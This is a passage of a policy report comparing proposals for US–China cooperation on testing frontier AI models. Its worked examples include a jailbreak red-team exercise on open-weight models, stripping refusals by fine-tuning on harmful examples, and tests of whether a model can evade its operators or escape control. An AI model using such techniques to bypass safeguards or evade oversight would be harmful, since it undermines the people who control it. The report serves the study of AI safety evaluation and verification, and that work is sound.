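Sheehan, MacCarthy and Schonander all want to keep the talks free of bargaining, and they expect each country to test its models out of self-interest. Sheehan imagines Chinese officials offering to do more on safety if the United States loosens its controls on chip exports. He would reject such an offer, arguing that AI safety is a changing problem that requires sustained effort, and that a government that works on it only as a concession will do so half-heartedly. MacCarthy and Schonander similarly reject trading access to chips for limits on China's open-weight models.

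MacCarthy and Schonander consider two other suggestions too ambitious for now. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would constrain China's AI development and modestly constrain America's. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, thinks the talks could produce a crisis mechanism with red lines on cyber operations, biosecurity and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander would postpone red lines and leave any negotiation on international regulation to a separate forum.

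Ruling out bargains protects the exchange when trade talks go badly, because neither side has made its testing conditional on anything. But it also leaves negotiators without leverage. If Chinese testers decided not to study biological risks, American experts could explain why they should but offer them nothing in return. Sheehan accepts this limitation. He regards a binding agreement as a bonus and concedes that his approach might be insufficient if the technology becomes dangerous enough.

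MacCarthy and Schonander would also keep Chinese access to restricted American models off the agenda. They recognise that access might help Chinese institutions defend their networks, but consider it politically impossible after Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request to use Mythos, a model that finds unknown software flaws. The United States, for its part, would not use the talks to press China to stop publishing its models' weights. China would see such pressure as an attempt to hold back its industry, and the Trump administration has itself encouraged American open-weight models.

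The two exclusions have unequal effects. A rule that neither side discusses access would preserve the advantage that American testers already get from China's open-weight models. This helps explain why the design is easier to defend in Washington, though Chinese officials might find it less attractive.

### Working groups and shared terms

Adam Conner, Damian Murphy and Jonathan Fritz went further in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. They wrote it for the September talks and were mainly worried about humans losing control of advanced models. They proposed a working group of officials, scientists, companies and non-governmental safety organisations, in which each country would explain how it uses tests and restrictions to moderate the speed of AI development.

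The group would also explore what China means by "joint testing" of abilities that could cause serious harm, though the United States would consult its allies first. Conner, Murphy and Fritz therefore treat the exchange of methods as a starting point, and would also have the two countries share at least some findings. They wanted American officials to open the September talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack and take questions from the Chinese delegation. They also wanted both countries to publish their latest research on alignment and on controlling models. They think publishing might benefit the United States even if China didn't reciprocate, because Chinese developers could use the research to make their own models safer.

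Others would begin by agreeing on terms. Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a research institute in Beijing, favours shared terms for AI risks without sharing model parameters (weights). A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, which helped write the glossary with Brookings, suggests using three risk categories from the International AI Safety Report: misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions and systemic risks. It calls misuse by non-state actors the most promising subject for early cooperation.

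Some American analysts hold a similar view. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue that would, among other things, develop shared definitions of AI risks and incidents. They model it on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries' armed forces discuss safety at sea. They think the dialogue could last if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some practical value in attending.

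The four main proposals answer the questions about testers, models, access and results as follows.

| | What would the testers examine? | Who would the testers be? | What access would they have? | Who would see the results? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Singer | Their own country's models, for severe dangers to both countries | Developers, independent evaluators and public bodies at home | Whatever developers grant at home; no foreign access to a model's inner workings | The home country; the other side learns only how to run the tests |
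| Sheehan | Their own country's models, for abilities such as discovering pathogens or evading control | Each country's own testers | Not specified | The home country, with limited sharing of emerging threats |
| MacCarthy and Schonander | Their own country's models before release, for three kinds of risk | Each country's own testers | Not specified, but no Chinese access to restricted American models | Not specified; the exchange covers "evaluations" |
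| Center for American Progress | Models that could escape human control or cause other serious harm | Each country's own testers at first; the working group would explore joint testing | Not specified | Not specified; the working group hears how each country uses tests |

### A biological-risk study

Suppose an American AI laboratory wants to know whether a new model would help an amateur make a biological weapon. It chooses a harmless experiment that requires similar skills, recruits 60 people with little laboratory experience to attempt it, and divides them at random into two groups of 30. Both groups may use the internet, but only one may also use the model. After several weeks, judges who don't know which group each person was in decide who completed the experiment.

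Twelve people succeed with the model's help and six without it, which are success rates of 40% and 20%. With such small groups, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +43 percentage points, so the model may have made no difference. The laboratory would have needed about 80 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of this size.

At a meeting with Chinese scientists, the Americans could explain this mistake without mentioning the model. A Chinese laboratory could then recruit 160 people for its own study instead of wasting months on one that was too small. Knight and Singer don't work through a case in this detail, but their rule suggests roughly the following division.

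| Part of the study | What the Americans would explain | What they would keep at home |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | How to recruit them, how to assign them to groups and how many to include | Personal details |
| Laboratory | Security rules and general criteria for choosing a harmless experiment | The dangerous procedure that the experiment represents |
| Model | How to give every participant the same tools and training | The model's name and weights, and the prompts or fine-tuning that made it most helpful |
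| Scoring | How to grade the work fairly | Transcripts that show where the model helped |
| Results | Nothing | Success rates in each group |

Some of these limits would be hard to keep. If the Americans recommended a particular experiment because it resembled the hardest step in making a pathogen, they would reveal to the Chinese scientists which step was hardest. They could give general criteria instead, but then the Chinese laboratory might choose an easier experiment and get a misleading result. A change in the type of participant could also give information away. If an American laboratory that used to recruit amateurs began to ask how best to recruit trained virologists, its Chinese counterparts might guess that its models already help amateurs and that it has moved on to a more worrying question.

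The Chinese and American laboratories would each learn more about their own country's models, but neither would learn what the other found. The exchange could still prevent harm, because a Chinese developer that discovered a serious danger could add safeguards before publishing its model for anyone to download.

### How a test can teach a skill or reveal a secret

Test designers usually want automatic tests, which a computer can run thousands of times without a person to grade the answers. This also makes the tests useful for training. In the practice network described earlier, a model succeeds if it returns a secret string of characters. A developer could have its model attack the network thousands of times and reinforce whatever worked, using the tester's scoring rule to train the model to hack. *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the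 American research organisation RAND, gives this as a reason for caution about sharing evaluations of offensive cyber abilities.

A test can help a developer build a more dangerous model even if the developer never trains on it. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, point out that a score gives a developer something to aim for. If a team wants a model that can attack networks, it can use a reliable test to choose which version to keep.

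Testers also have to draw out the best performance a model can manage, since a weak attempt could make a dangerous model look safe. Many of the techniques for doing this, known as elicitation, work just as well outside the test. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved language models' performance on many tasks. Testers found this instruction valuable, and some developers now build it into the standing instructions for their reasoning models. If American testers had kept such a technique secret and then explained it to a Chinese laboratory, they would have improved Chinese models in general.

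A conversation about testing can also reveal how advanced a country's models are. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes several ways this could happen. If a developer discloses that it has started to red-team its models for a particular danger, listeners may infer that the models are close to posing it. Some advice makes sense only for models above a certain level of ability, so giving it implies that the speaker has such a model. Some test methods work only with a particular type of model, so sharing them could reveal the model's design.

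Guest and Williams add that a government might prefer its rivals to be bad at testing. A country that can't measure how well its models hack will find it harder to plan attacks that rely on them. This is a drawback of helping China to test its models, whereas Sheehan hopes both countries will get better at testing. Which consideration matters more depends on whether American officials fear a deliberate Chinese attack more than an accident or a criminal using a Chinese model.

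Sharing safety knowledge can also encourage people to take more risks. According to RAND, more reliable AI would be more likely to be used in military and other critical systems, where a remaining fault could cause a crisis. A similar worry was one reason the United States decided not to share permissive action links with Pakistan. These are electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The United States had shared information about them with the Soviet Union, but American officials worried that Pakistan might feel safe enough with them to keep its weapons at higher readiness.

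Supporters of cooperation often cite the Soviet case, which shows that a country can benefit from making a rival's technology safer. But the locks were unusually easy to share because, as Bucknall and colleagues note, the early designs were simple enough for Americans to explain without revealing sensitive information about weapons. A good hacking test can make a model better at hacking, whereas a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful. The comparison therefore fits laboratory security rules or statistical methods better than it fits practice networks.

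One reply is that secrecy would achieve little because China's researchers are skilled enough to work out most of these techniques themselves. RAND partly accepts this but argues that even a few months' lead could matter, especially if progress speeds up. RAND, Guest and Williams, and Bucknall and colleagues all reason from examples and from how the technology works, and none of them measure how much a rival has gained from a shared test. Their warnings are convincing for specific attacks and training environments, but they don't show that discussing sample sizes would give away anything important.

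### How evaluations rank against other topics

RAND considers evaluations one of the riskier areas for cooperation. It suggests that American experts avoid technical cooperation and instead discuss subjects such as risk-management frameworks, how to define red lines, incident reporting and how to run a safety institute. These discussions could still encourage riskier uses of AI, but they would avoid the most sensitive details. RAND thinks the United States could learn from China about incident reporting, which all three Chinese AI regulations at the time required in some form.

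Bucknall and colleagues compared four areas of technical cooperation: verification methods, shared protocols, infrastructure and evaluations. For each, they asked whether cooperation might advance dangerous abilities generally, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information or create an opportunity for sabotage. They judged verification and protocols less challenging than infrastructure and evaluations, but did not recommend that countries avoid the harder two. Their team of 22 includes Singer, so their support for cautious cooperation is not entirely independent of his article with Knight.

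They also found that some evaluations are much more sensitive to share than others. Testing whether a model produces false or biased content requires no military secrets, and neither does research on why test results are unreliable. General-purpose software for running tests, such as the Inspect framework from Britain's AI Safety Institute, is probably safe to share. Tests of a model's hacking ability are more sensitive, and so is any joint exercise that gives foreign testers privileged access to a model or the machines that run it.

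Guest and Williams don't rank their topics, but their list of those they consider lower risk includes some kinds of evaluation. They are comfortable with discussions of how much access auditors should have and how to keep them independent. They would also let experts share technical details of tests for "evasive" abilities, which would help an AI system escape human control, such as copying itself to another server. They leave out tests for offensive abilities, such as knowledge of how to build a biological weapon. They reason that a country can use a model's skill with pathogens against a rival, but has little use for a model that evades its own operators.

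Of Sheehan's two examples, the test for evading a human operator would meet this standard, but the test for discovering new pathogens would not. Even the first is less clearly safe than it was when Guest and Williams wrote in May 2024. To leave a sealed test environment, a model has to find and exploit flaws in computer systems, much as it would to attack a company. Guest and Williams also warned that tests of whether a model can act independently might help developers build better agents of any kind.

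The dangers that experts most want the two countries to discuss are often the ones with the most sensitive tests. *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 American and Chinese documents to find common ground. For *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, former American diplomat Jay Kimmel asked seven former US officials and six experts from unofficial AI dialogues to rate twelve topics from 1 to 5 for their value and for the chance that official talks would make progress. Some of the topics came from an earlier version of the study by Siddiqui and colleagues.

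When Kimmel combined the two ratings, the topics near the top included chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats, biosecurity controls on models, risks from non-state actors, and nuclear risk. The former officials were much more pessimistic than the others. They gave only nuclear risk and the use of new models to repair flaws in open-source software a better than even chance of productive talks. Thirteen people, most of them Kimmel's own contacts, can't represent expert opinion. But other authors also favour biological risks and non-state actors as topics, because neither government wants a terrorist to have a biological weapon.

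Knight and Singer propose a way to discuss biological risks without sharing the sensitive parts of a test. Most of what they propose exchanging, such as rules for organising a study, is closer to what Bucknall and colleagues call protocols than to what they call evaluations. The ranking therefore supports this kind of exchange more than it might seem to.

Bucknall and colleagues consider protocols safe to share mainly because they codify what both sides already know. A Chinese laboratory that has run several biological studies would therefore learn little from hearing about random assignment or sample sizes. It would be more interested in how American testers get a model to give its best help, which Knight and Singer would withhold. The exchange would most help laboratories new to this work, and would become less useful as they gained experience.

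### What an exchange would reveal about the other side's models

Exchanging methods can't prove anything about a particular model. Chinese scientists might describe an excellent biological study that no Chinese developer has carried out, or a developer might run the study, get an alarming result and release the model anyway. The Chinese side would have the same suspicions about the Americans, and under Knight and Singer's rule neither delegation could ask to see the results.

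Sheehan replies that the talks don't depend on trust. He wants them to build confidence in the other side's understanding of the risks, not in its intentions. The Americans shouldn't believe Chinese officials just because they claim to take a danger "very seriously", but over several meetings it often becomes obvious whether a delegation has thought seriously about a problem. Someone who has run a biological study can explain why the first design failed, what the safety committee objected to and how many participants dropped out, while someone who has only read about such studies will struggle to answer follow-up questions.

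Sheehan considers this evidence useful when combined with an analysis of the other country's interests, but admits it doesn't guarantee action. He also thinks some knowledge is better than none, because leaders who hear nothing about a rival's safeguards will assume it has abandoned them to win the race. Learning that China tests its models seriously could weaken the argument that the United States would fall behind if it did the same.

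Each country could improve its own tests even if the other lied about everything, which is a good reply to the claim that the exchange would be pointless. The argument is less persuasive about what American officials would learn. The scientists at the meeting might be very capable but have no influence over a company that is about to release a model. A delegation could also prepare carefully to give the impression it wants. The more strictly both sides refuse to discuss findings, the fewer follow-up questions they can ask.

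Kimmel reports that sceptics of talks with China also worry that both governments may have reasons to talk and do nothing. A dialogue gives leaders something to announce after a summit and makes them look responsible. The parallel approach limits the damage if talks produce nothing, because neither country would wait for the other before testing its own models. It also avoids a promise like the one Xi made in 2015, when the two governments agreed not to hack commercial secrets for competitive advantage. Kimmel describes that agreement as short-lived and unenforceable, since neither side trusted the other to judge what counted as intent. An exchange of methods contains no such promise to break, but it also gives the United States no grounds for complaint if China's testers never use what they learn.

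## Proposals for shared red-team exercises and common test standards

*China, US can compete and cooperate on AI* (Castro, 2025) proposes that American and Chinese testers attack the same model together. Each side could watch the other work, and both would see what they found. Daniel Castro is a vice-president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington. Some members of Congress would instead have the two countries agree on common test standards, which each could apply to its own models.

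### Castro's joint exercises

Castro would limit cooperation to dangers that cross borders. A faulty self-driving car in Shenzhen harms people in Shenzhen, and Chinese law can deal with it, but a model that helps someone design a chemical weapon could harm people anywhere. He doesn't want the two countries to harmonise their laws. He argues that both already fund research into how models can be misused, and that working together would reduce duplicated effort and cover more of the risks.

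He would begin with incident reports. If a model produced malicious code, for example, researchers would document the incident and share the report with their counterparts in the other country. The next step would be joint red-team exercises under "academic or multilateral frameworks with strict intellectual property protections". He doesn't say which model would be tested, who would employ the testers, how much access they would have or who would see the results.

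Shared red-team exercises might be easier to arrange than incident reporting. In the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Kendra Schaefer, who studies technology policy at the consultancy Trivium, discussed how China might respond to a major AI security incident. China's handling of COVID-19 suggests that it would withhold details of what happened. A planned exercise is less awkward because nothing has gone wrong and nobody is looking for someone to blame.

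Castro claims that none of this work requires trust, only technical competence and coordination. This is nearly true for an open-weight model, which testers can download without permission, but the developer of a closed model would have to give foreign testers a version without safeguards and trust them not to use its answers to train a competitor. The article appeared in China Daily, a state newspaper, but with a disclaimer about the author's views, so its publication doesn't show that the Chinese government supports the idea.

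Castro cites Cold War cooperation between American and Soviet laboratories on nuclear materials and reactor safety as a precedent. But the best-known programme to secure nuclear material began in 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed and when Russia needed American money, which weakens the precedent. *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) points to a closer parallel, the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. American scientists measured a nuclear explosion at a Soviet test site, and Soviet scientists measured one in Nevada. This let the two countries compare their instruments before relying on them to enforce a treaty.

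Brundage and Werner want the United States and China to make AI commitments that each can verify, probably by tracking the use of computing power. They don't propose a joint test of a model. Still, an open-weight model could give both countries' AI testers the same thing to measure, as those two explosions did for nuclear scientists.

### An exercise on an open-weight model, step by step

Castro outlines an exercise but gives few details, so the organisers would have to fill in the right-hand column of this table themselves.

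| Step | What Castro supplies | What he leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the model | It should be "advanced" | Which model, and whether each country contributes one |
| Find a host | An academic or multilateral framework | The institution, the country and the budget |
| Recruit the testers | Researchers | Who selects them and who employs them |
| Write the rules | A controlled test for potential misuse | Which risks, how long, and how to score the answers |
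| Attack the safeguards | Deliberate probing | The techniques, and whether the teams share them |
| Retrain the model | Research on how to stop people from bypassing safeguards this way | How much retraining, and who keeps the altered copies |
| Protect secrets | Strict intellectual property protections | What counts as property, and who settles disputes |
| Publish | Technical research channels, which he suggests for incident reports | What to withhold, and who reads the results first |

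The example below is one way to fill the gaps, and its details are not Castro's.

Suppose a university in Singapore agrees to host the exercise and recruits six testers from each country, none of whom works for a company whose model is being tested. They choose two open-weight models, one American and one Chinese, because testing only a Chinese model would look like an inspection of China. But the models would not be evenly matched, since most American frontier models are closed. The Chinese model would probably be close to China's best, while the American one could be well behind the best American models.

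American testers have a practical reason to care about Chinese models. According to the Trivium China Podcast, roughly 70% of the derivative models on Hugging Face are based on Chinese ones. A weakness in a popular Chinese model could therefore turn up in products that American companies have built and named themselves.

Both teams download the weights and compare digital fingerprints of the files. If the fingerprints match, the teams have identical models, and neither has to trust the developer or the other team about that.

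Next, the testers write the rules and file them with the host, so nobody can change them after seeing the results. They agree on 200 requests that a careful developer would want its model to refuse, half in English and half in Mandarin. They pick requests whose answers are already in textbooks, so a successful jailbreak doesn't create new dangerous knowledge. A tester may spend up to an hour on each request.

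Success is harder to judge than it was with the practice network, where the model either found the secret string or didn't. An American grader and a Chinese grader separately read all 200 answers and mark each as harmful or harmless. Suppose they produce the following result for the Chinese model.

| | Chinese grader: harmful | Chinese grader: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **American grader: harmful** | 45 | 15 |
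| **American grader: harmless** | 15 | 125 |

The graders agree on 170 of the 200 answers, or 85%. But each called 30% of the answers harmful, and two people who did that at random would still agree 58% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Here it is (0.85 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.64. That is respectable, but the remaining disagreement still affects the measured success rate. The testers defeated the safeguards 22.5% of the time if the report counts only answers that both graders called harmful, and 37.5% if it counts answers that either grader called harmful.

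A third reviewer could settle the 30 disputed answers, but the testers should also check what those answers have in common. If most of them concern hacking, the two countries may disagree about how much detail makes an explanation dangerous. They would do better to discover this in an exercise than in an argument over whether a real model has crossed an agreed limit.

The testers could then retrain copies of each model on 10, 100 and 1,000 examples of harmful requests that receive helpful answers, and repeat the test each time. If the refusals disappear after 10 examples, the safeguards offer almost no protection once the weights are public. The host would keep the altered copies on its own machines and delete them afterwards. The testers could also study the inner workings of each model to find out how refusals work. But RAND warns that such research has in a few cases inspired more efficient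 designs. These help developers that are short of chips, as Chinese developers are, without making any model safer.

Castro's "strict intellectual property protections" would mostly protect the testers, because the model's weights are already public. An American company might contribute software to the exercise that automatically generates thousands of attacks, but not want Chinese testers to copy it. The company could run the software behind a restricted interface and share only the attacks that worked. The Chinese testers could then replay those attacks on their own copy of the model to check whether they work.

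Sharing a jailbreak with American teammates might raise legal problems for Chinese testers. Chinese rules from 2021 prohibit giving undisclosed software vulnerabilities to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. It is unclear whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability, so the testers would need to find out before sharing one.

Security researchers often give a company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. The testers could give the two developers the same notice, but it would help less than usual. The developers could improve their next models, but they couldn't recall the copies that people have already downloaded. A joint paper in English and Chinese could report how often the attacks worked, how the graders disagreed and how much retraining it took to remove the refusals, but it would leave out the successful prompts. Keeping the prompts from either government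 would achieve little, because government testers could repeat the exercise on the same weights.

Participants would learn some attack techniques from each other, a risk with any shared test. A more basic limitation is that the exercise wouldn't cover the closed American models that are probably the most dangerous. But by Casper and Mindermann's estimate, open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only 3 to 12 months, so the exercise would give an idea of what anyone will soon be able to do with a downloaded model. If relations broke down halfway through, the countries could also cancel the exercise without either having lost a secret model.

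### The open-source safety statement

A year before his article, Castro helped organise a workshop on open-source AI safety, held on 10 and 11 December 2024 at Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. ITIF's Center for Data Innovation, which he directs, worked with the participants on a list of priorities. In *Statement on Enhancing International Collaboration on Open-Source AI Safety*, Castro argues that open-source models are a good subject for cooperation because they are already public.

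The workshop group asked for reliable ways of testing open-source models "that can be trusted globally, even between countries with strained relationships", according to the Center for Data Innovation's text. The group also wanted consistent procedures for reporting incidents. It asked for clarity on whether standards bodies or government AI safety institutes should define the standards, and said the process should not belong to any one country. It asked governments not to restrict joint research through policy or funding decisions, and suggested holding conferences where researchers from every region can get visas.

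Nobody signed the statement, so it has no Chinese institutional endorsement. The workshop followed the Chatham House Rule, which keeps participants' names and employers confidential, and the text says that individual participants may disagree with some or all of it. A Chinese university hosted the meeting, which suggests that the university was comfortable with the subject. But the IDAIS statements are much better evidence of what Chinese experts support, because Chinese experts signed them. The best argument for anonymity is that people can discuss a sensitive subject more frankly when they don't have to defend every sentence to their employers.

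The group left open who would run the tests and who would see the results. It did note that countries' different ideas of safety and security complicate common standards. The Chinese word 安全 (*ānquán*) covers both. An American might read a "safety test" as a check for accidents, while a Chinese colleague might expect it to include attacks on the system or threats to public order.

The statement also directs researchers to the "marginal" risk of open-source models, meaning the danger they add to what already exists. The result depends on what testers use as the baseline. For example, 20% of amateurs might be able to complete a risky laboratory task using only the internet, and each new open-weight model might raise that rate by 3 percentage points over the model before it. Testers who compared each model with its predecessor and allowed an increase of up to 5 points would pass every model,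 even though the success rate would reach 35% by the fifth. American and Chinese testers could run the same experiment and reach opposite conclusions if one team compared the fifth model with the internet alone and the other compared it with the fourth model.

### The Liccardo–Kiley bill

Two California members of the House, Sam Liccardo and Kevin Kiley, want the administration to negotiate common standards directly with China. Under their bill, the State Department and other agencies would seek binding safeguards on how the two countries test models, audit developers, disclose information, report incidents and verify each other's compliance. Liccardo called for "shared safety metrics, rigorous evaluation protocols, standardized testing, and critical verification mechanisms", according to IANS's *US bill seeks AI safety pact with China*. The talks would focus on loss of human control, models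 that don't do what their makers intend, major cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Liccardo thinks technical experts need to do much of the work before political leaders can usefully negotiate. The bill would therefore remove legal barriers that prevent American safety experts from holding narrowly defined discussions with Chinese experts. Export-control rules are probably among these barriers, since explaining controlled technology to a foreign citizen can legally count as exporting it. An engineer who isn't sure whether a test method is controlled has good reason not to discuss it.

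The bill would also authorise $100 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, but Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate act. CAISI would bring together experts from companies, universities and civil society to develop common standards for testing, evaluation and verification. For comparison, Congress gave CAISI's parent agency, NIST, $10 million for the 2026 financial year to evaluate Chinese frontier models and estimate how far they trail American ones, according to The Star's *US lawmakers move to mandate first comprehensive review of China’s AI capabilities* (2026).

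Participants could not share proprietary intellectual property, information that would help someone distil a model, or sensitive cybersecurity and national security information. The Commerce Department would also have to seek protections against distillation. These limits reflect opinion in both parties. In April 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 43–0 for a bill to identify and punish foreign organisations that distil American models, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*.

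The limits would make it very hard to hold a joint exercise on a closed American model, because Chinese testers could use the answers they collected to distil it. An exercise on an open-weight model would avoid this problem, as would a common standard that each country applied to its own models. The sponsors leave negotiators to decide which approach to take, who would run the tests and who would see the results. The State and Commerce departments would have to update Congress every month on the progress of the talks, but not on the dangers of any model.

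Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, describes a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would require the largest American developers to submit to independent reviews, but the House has not passed it. American negotiators could therefore be in the awkward position of asking China for audits that federal law doesn't require at home. Liccardo responds that both the large developers and safety advocates already support outside auditing, so Congress could act on it fairly quickly.

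Sheehan, MacCarthy and Schonander, who want to keep the talks free of bargaining, would probably object to the word "binding". Liccardo doesn't expect goodwill from China. He compares the talks to those with the Soviet Union, which Americans held because their lives depended on it. His bill would also allow experts to start talking before the two governments agree on anything, so it would have some benefits even if negotiations failed.

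Another concern is whether the American government is organised well enough to carry out an agreement. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that approval from national leaders produces "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise further action. The money for CAISI might help with evaluation, but it wouldn't settle which agency decides.

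The bill is unlikely to become law soon. The sponsors announced it on 22 September 2026 in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) had reported that the House would break after the week of 14 September and return after the midterm elections. The release calls the bill bipartisan, but Liccardo is a Democrat and Kiley an independent, so it started without a Republican sponsor in a Republican-led House. Days before the announcement, Liccardo had told Saxena that he hadn't yet seen a serious AI bill reach the floor.

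Some lawmakers hope to pass AI legislation before the new Congress begins on 3 January, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. They have mostly discussed domestic measures, such as requiring developers to be able to shut down a dangerous model. If the Liccardo–Kiley bill hasn't passed by then, it will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Trump doesn't need the bill to negotiate with China, and his administration has already begun. But without the bill, American experts would not get the legal protection, and CAISI would not get the money.

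### How a common test could keep its questions secret

A common standard is difficult to combine with a ban on sharing sensitive cybersecurity information. The two countries need to know that their tests are equivalent, but a good set of practice networks is itself sensitive. Examination boards adjust marks so that a pass means the same thing each year, even though the papers differ. The two countries could adjust scores from different tests in a similar way, although neither Liccardo nor Kiley has proposed this.

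The published standard would specify how many networks to build, which tools to give the model, how many attempts it gets and how to score them. Each country would then build its own networks and keep them secret. To find out which set is harder, both countries would run the same three open-weight models on their own networks and exchange only the success rates.

| Open-weight model | Success on American networks | Success on Chinese networks |
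|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 20% |
| B | 30% | 45% |
| C | 50% | 65% |

The Chinese networks are evidently easier. If the two countries want to require extra safeguards for any model that succeeds more than 30% of the time on the American networks, the equivalent limit on the Chinese networks is about 45%. A closed Chinese model that scores 40% on the Chinese networks would fall below that limit, since its score corresponds to roughly 26% on the American ones. Without the conversion, it would appear to exceed the 30% limit.

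The testers would need many attempts for the conversion to be reliable. With 50 attempts, a measured rate of 30% could easily be off by more than 10 points, which is nearly as large as the difference between the two sets. With 500 attempts, the margin shrinks to about 4 points. The conversion also works only if both sets test much the same skills. A model trained to attack web servers might do well on one set and badly on the other, and no single conversion would be accurate for it.

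Cheating would be easy, too. If Chinese testers falsely reported that model B succeeded 60% of the time on their networks, the Chinese limit would rise from 45% to 60%, and more powerful Chinese models would escape the extra safeguards. American testers could cheat in the same way. Neither side could detect the cheating unless it saw some of the other's secret networks or a mutually trusted observer watched the runs.

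### Other calls for common rules

On 23 September 2026, a day after Liccardo and Kiley announced their bill, 17 senators wrote to Trump before his meeting with Xi. They asked him to discuss standards for developing and testing models, ways to monitor them, and "technological verification" of any agreement between the two countries, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) adds that all 17 were Democrats and also asked him to consider a mutual pause in development. The leaders agreed to hold a dialogue and set up an incident channel but announced no testing standards.

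One of the signatories, Maria Cantwell of Washington state, was more cautious about China in her own plan two weeks later. She called for common safety standards with American allies, but for China she proposed an emergency hotline, according to IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China*. She also wanted tighter coordination of export controls to keep the most advanced American technology from adversaries. She may want to agree on standards with allies first, but China would then be less likely to accept them because it would not have helped write them.

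AI company employees' interest in international coordination has centred on the speed of development. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter calling on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. IFP recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together on guidelines for managing the risks of such research and on the technical capacity for verification. The recommendation is not specific to China and does not include a shared test of any model.

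The main proposals leave many of the practical questions unanswered.

| | What would the testers examine? | Who would the testers be? | What access would they have? | Who would see the results? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castro | "Advanced models", for potential misuse | Researchers; their employers are left open | Left open | Left open |
| Open-source safety statement | Open-source models and systems | Left open | The published weights, by implication | Left open |
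| Liccardo–Kiley bill | Frontier models, for loss of control, weapons and cyberattacks | Left to negotiators | Left to negotiators, but no sharing of trade secrets or material useful for distillation | Left to negotiators; Congress hears about the talks |
| Senators' letter | Frontier models | Left open | Left open | Left open |

### What if a country holds back its best model?

Under common standards or in joint exercises, a country could follow every rule while testing a model that isn't its best, and better test design can't fix this. An essay in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, raises the same problem about a more radical idea, that the United States and China should share their frontier models with each other. If each country always received the other's best model, neither could gain a decisive military advantage by building a better one. But either could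 secretly develop a stronger model and hand over an inferior one.

The essay proposes a joint laboratory to avoid a race for dominance, not to test models. The laboratory would have to be the best in the world. Both countries would have access to its models, so neither would need to ask permission to test them, and joint testing would become routine.

The laboratory would solve the problem only while it stayed ahead of everyone else. Both governments would have to give it more chips and better researchers than their own companies have, or stop those companies from overtaking it. The United States has just tightened restrictions on China's remote access to advanced chips, so it seems unlikely to supply them to a shared laboratory. A joint exercise on an open-weight model demands far less of either government, but it can't reveal whether a developer has a more dangerous unreleased model.

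## Proposals to check test results without handing over the model

An American company won't give Chinese testers the weights of its best model, nor will the testers share their best hacking test with the company. Both sides could still learn the score if a computer that neither controls alone ran the test and reported only the result. This would also cover closed models, unlike an exercise on an open-weight model.

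In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) consider what the two countries could verify about each other's AI. The Safe AI Forum, which runs the IDAIS meetings, published the paper on 24 November, and its twelve authors come from China, Europe and the United States. They discuss three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. They don't claim any of these is ready for a treaty. Some mechanisms are more mature than others, and practical arrangements will need more research and testing, as well as talks with governments and companies.

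Proposals to make AI developers' claims checkable predate the current talks. OpenAI's *Improving verifiability in AI development* introduced a 2020 report on ten ways to do this, including outside audits, audit trails and secure hardware. One of its questions was how a developer could verify that competitors weren't cutting corners. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds protection for whistleblowers and warns that self-reporting can't replace outside checks. Verification is harder between governments because a state can put far more money and skill into cheating than a company can.

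### From a goal to a checkable claim

Both governments could agree that no company should release a model able to attack a power grid on its own, but an inspector couldn't check a goal that broad. Shih and colleagues therefore examine how to turn governance goals into concrete claims. For hacking, a company might claim that a model with a particular digital fingerprint solved fewer than 30% of the problems in a particular test, with agreed tools and one attempt at each problem. The claim would also state that the company serves no other model to its customers.

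Each part of that sentence closes a loophole. Without the fingerprint, the company could test one model and sell another. Without the agreed tools, it could test the model without a command line, leaving it unable to attack anything. The part about customers stops the company from replacing the model after it passes.

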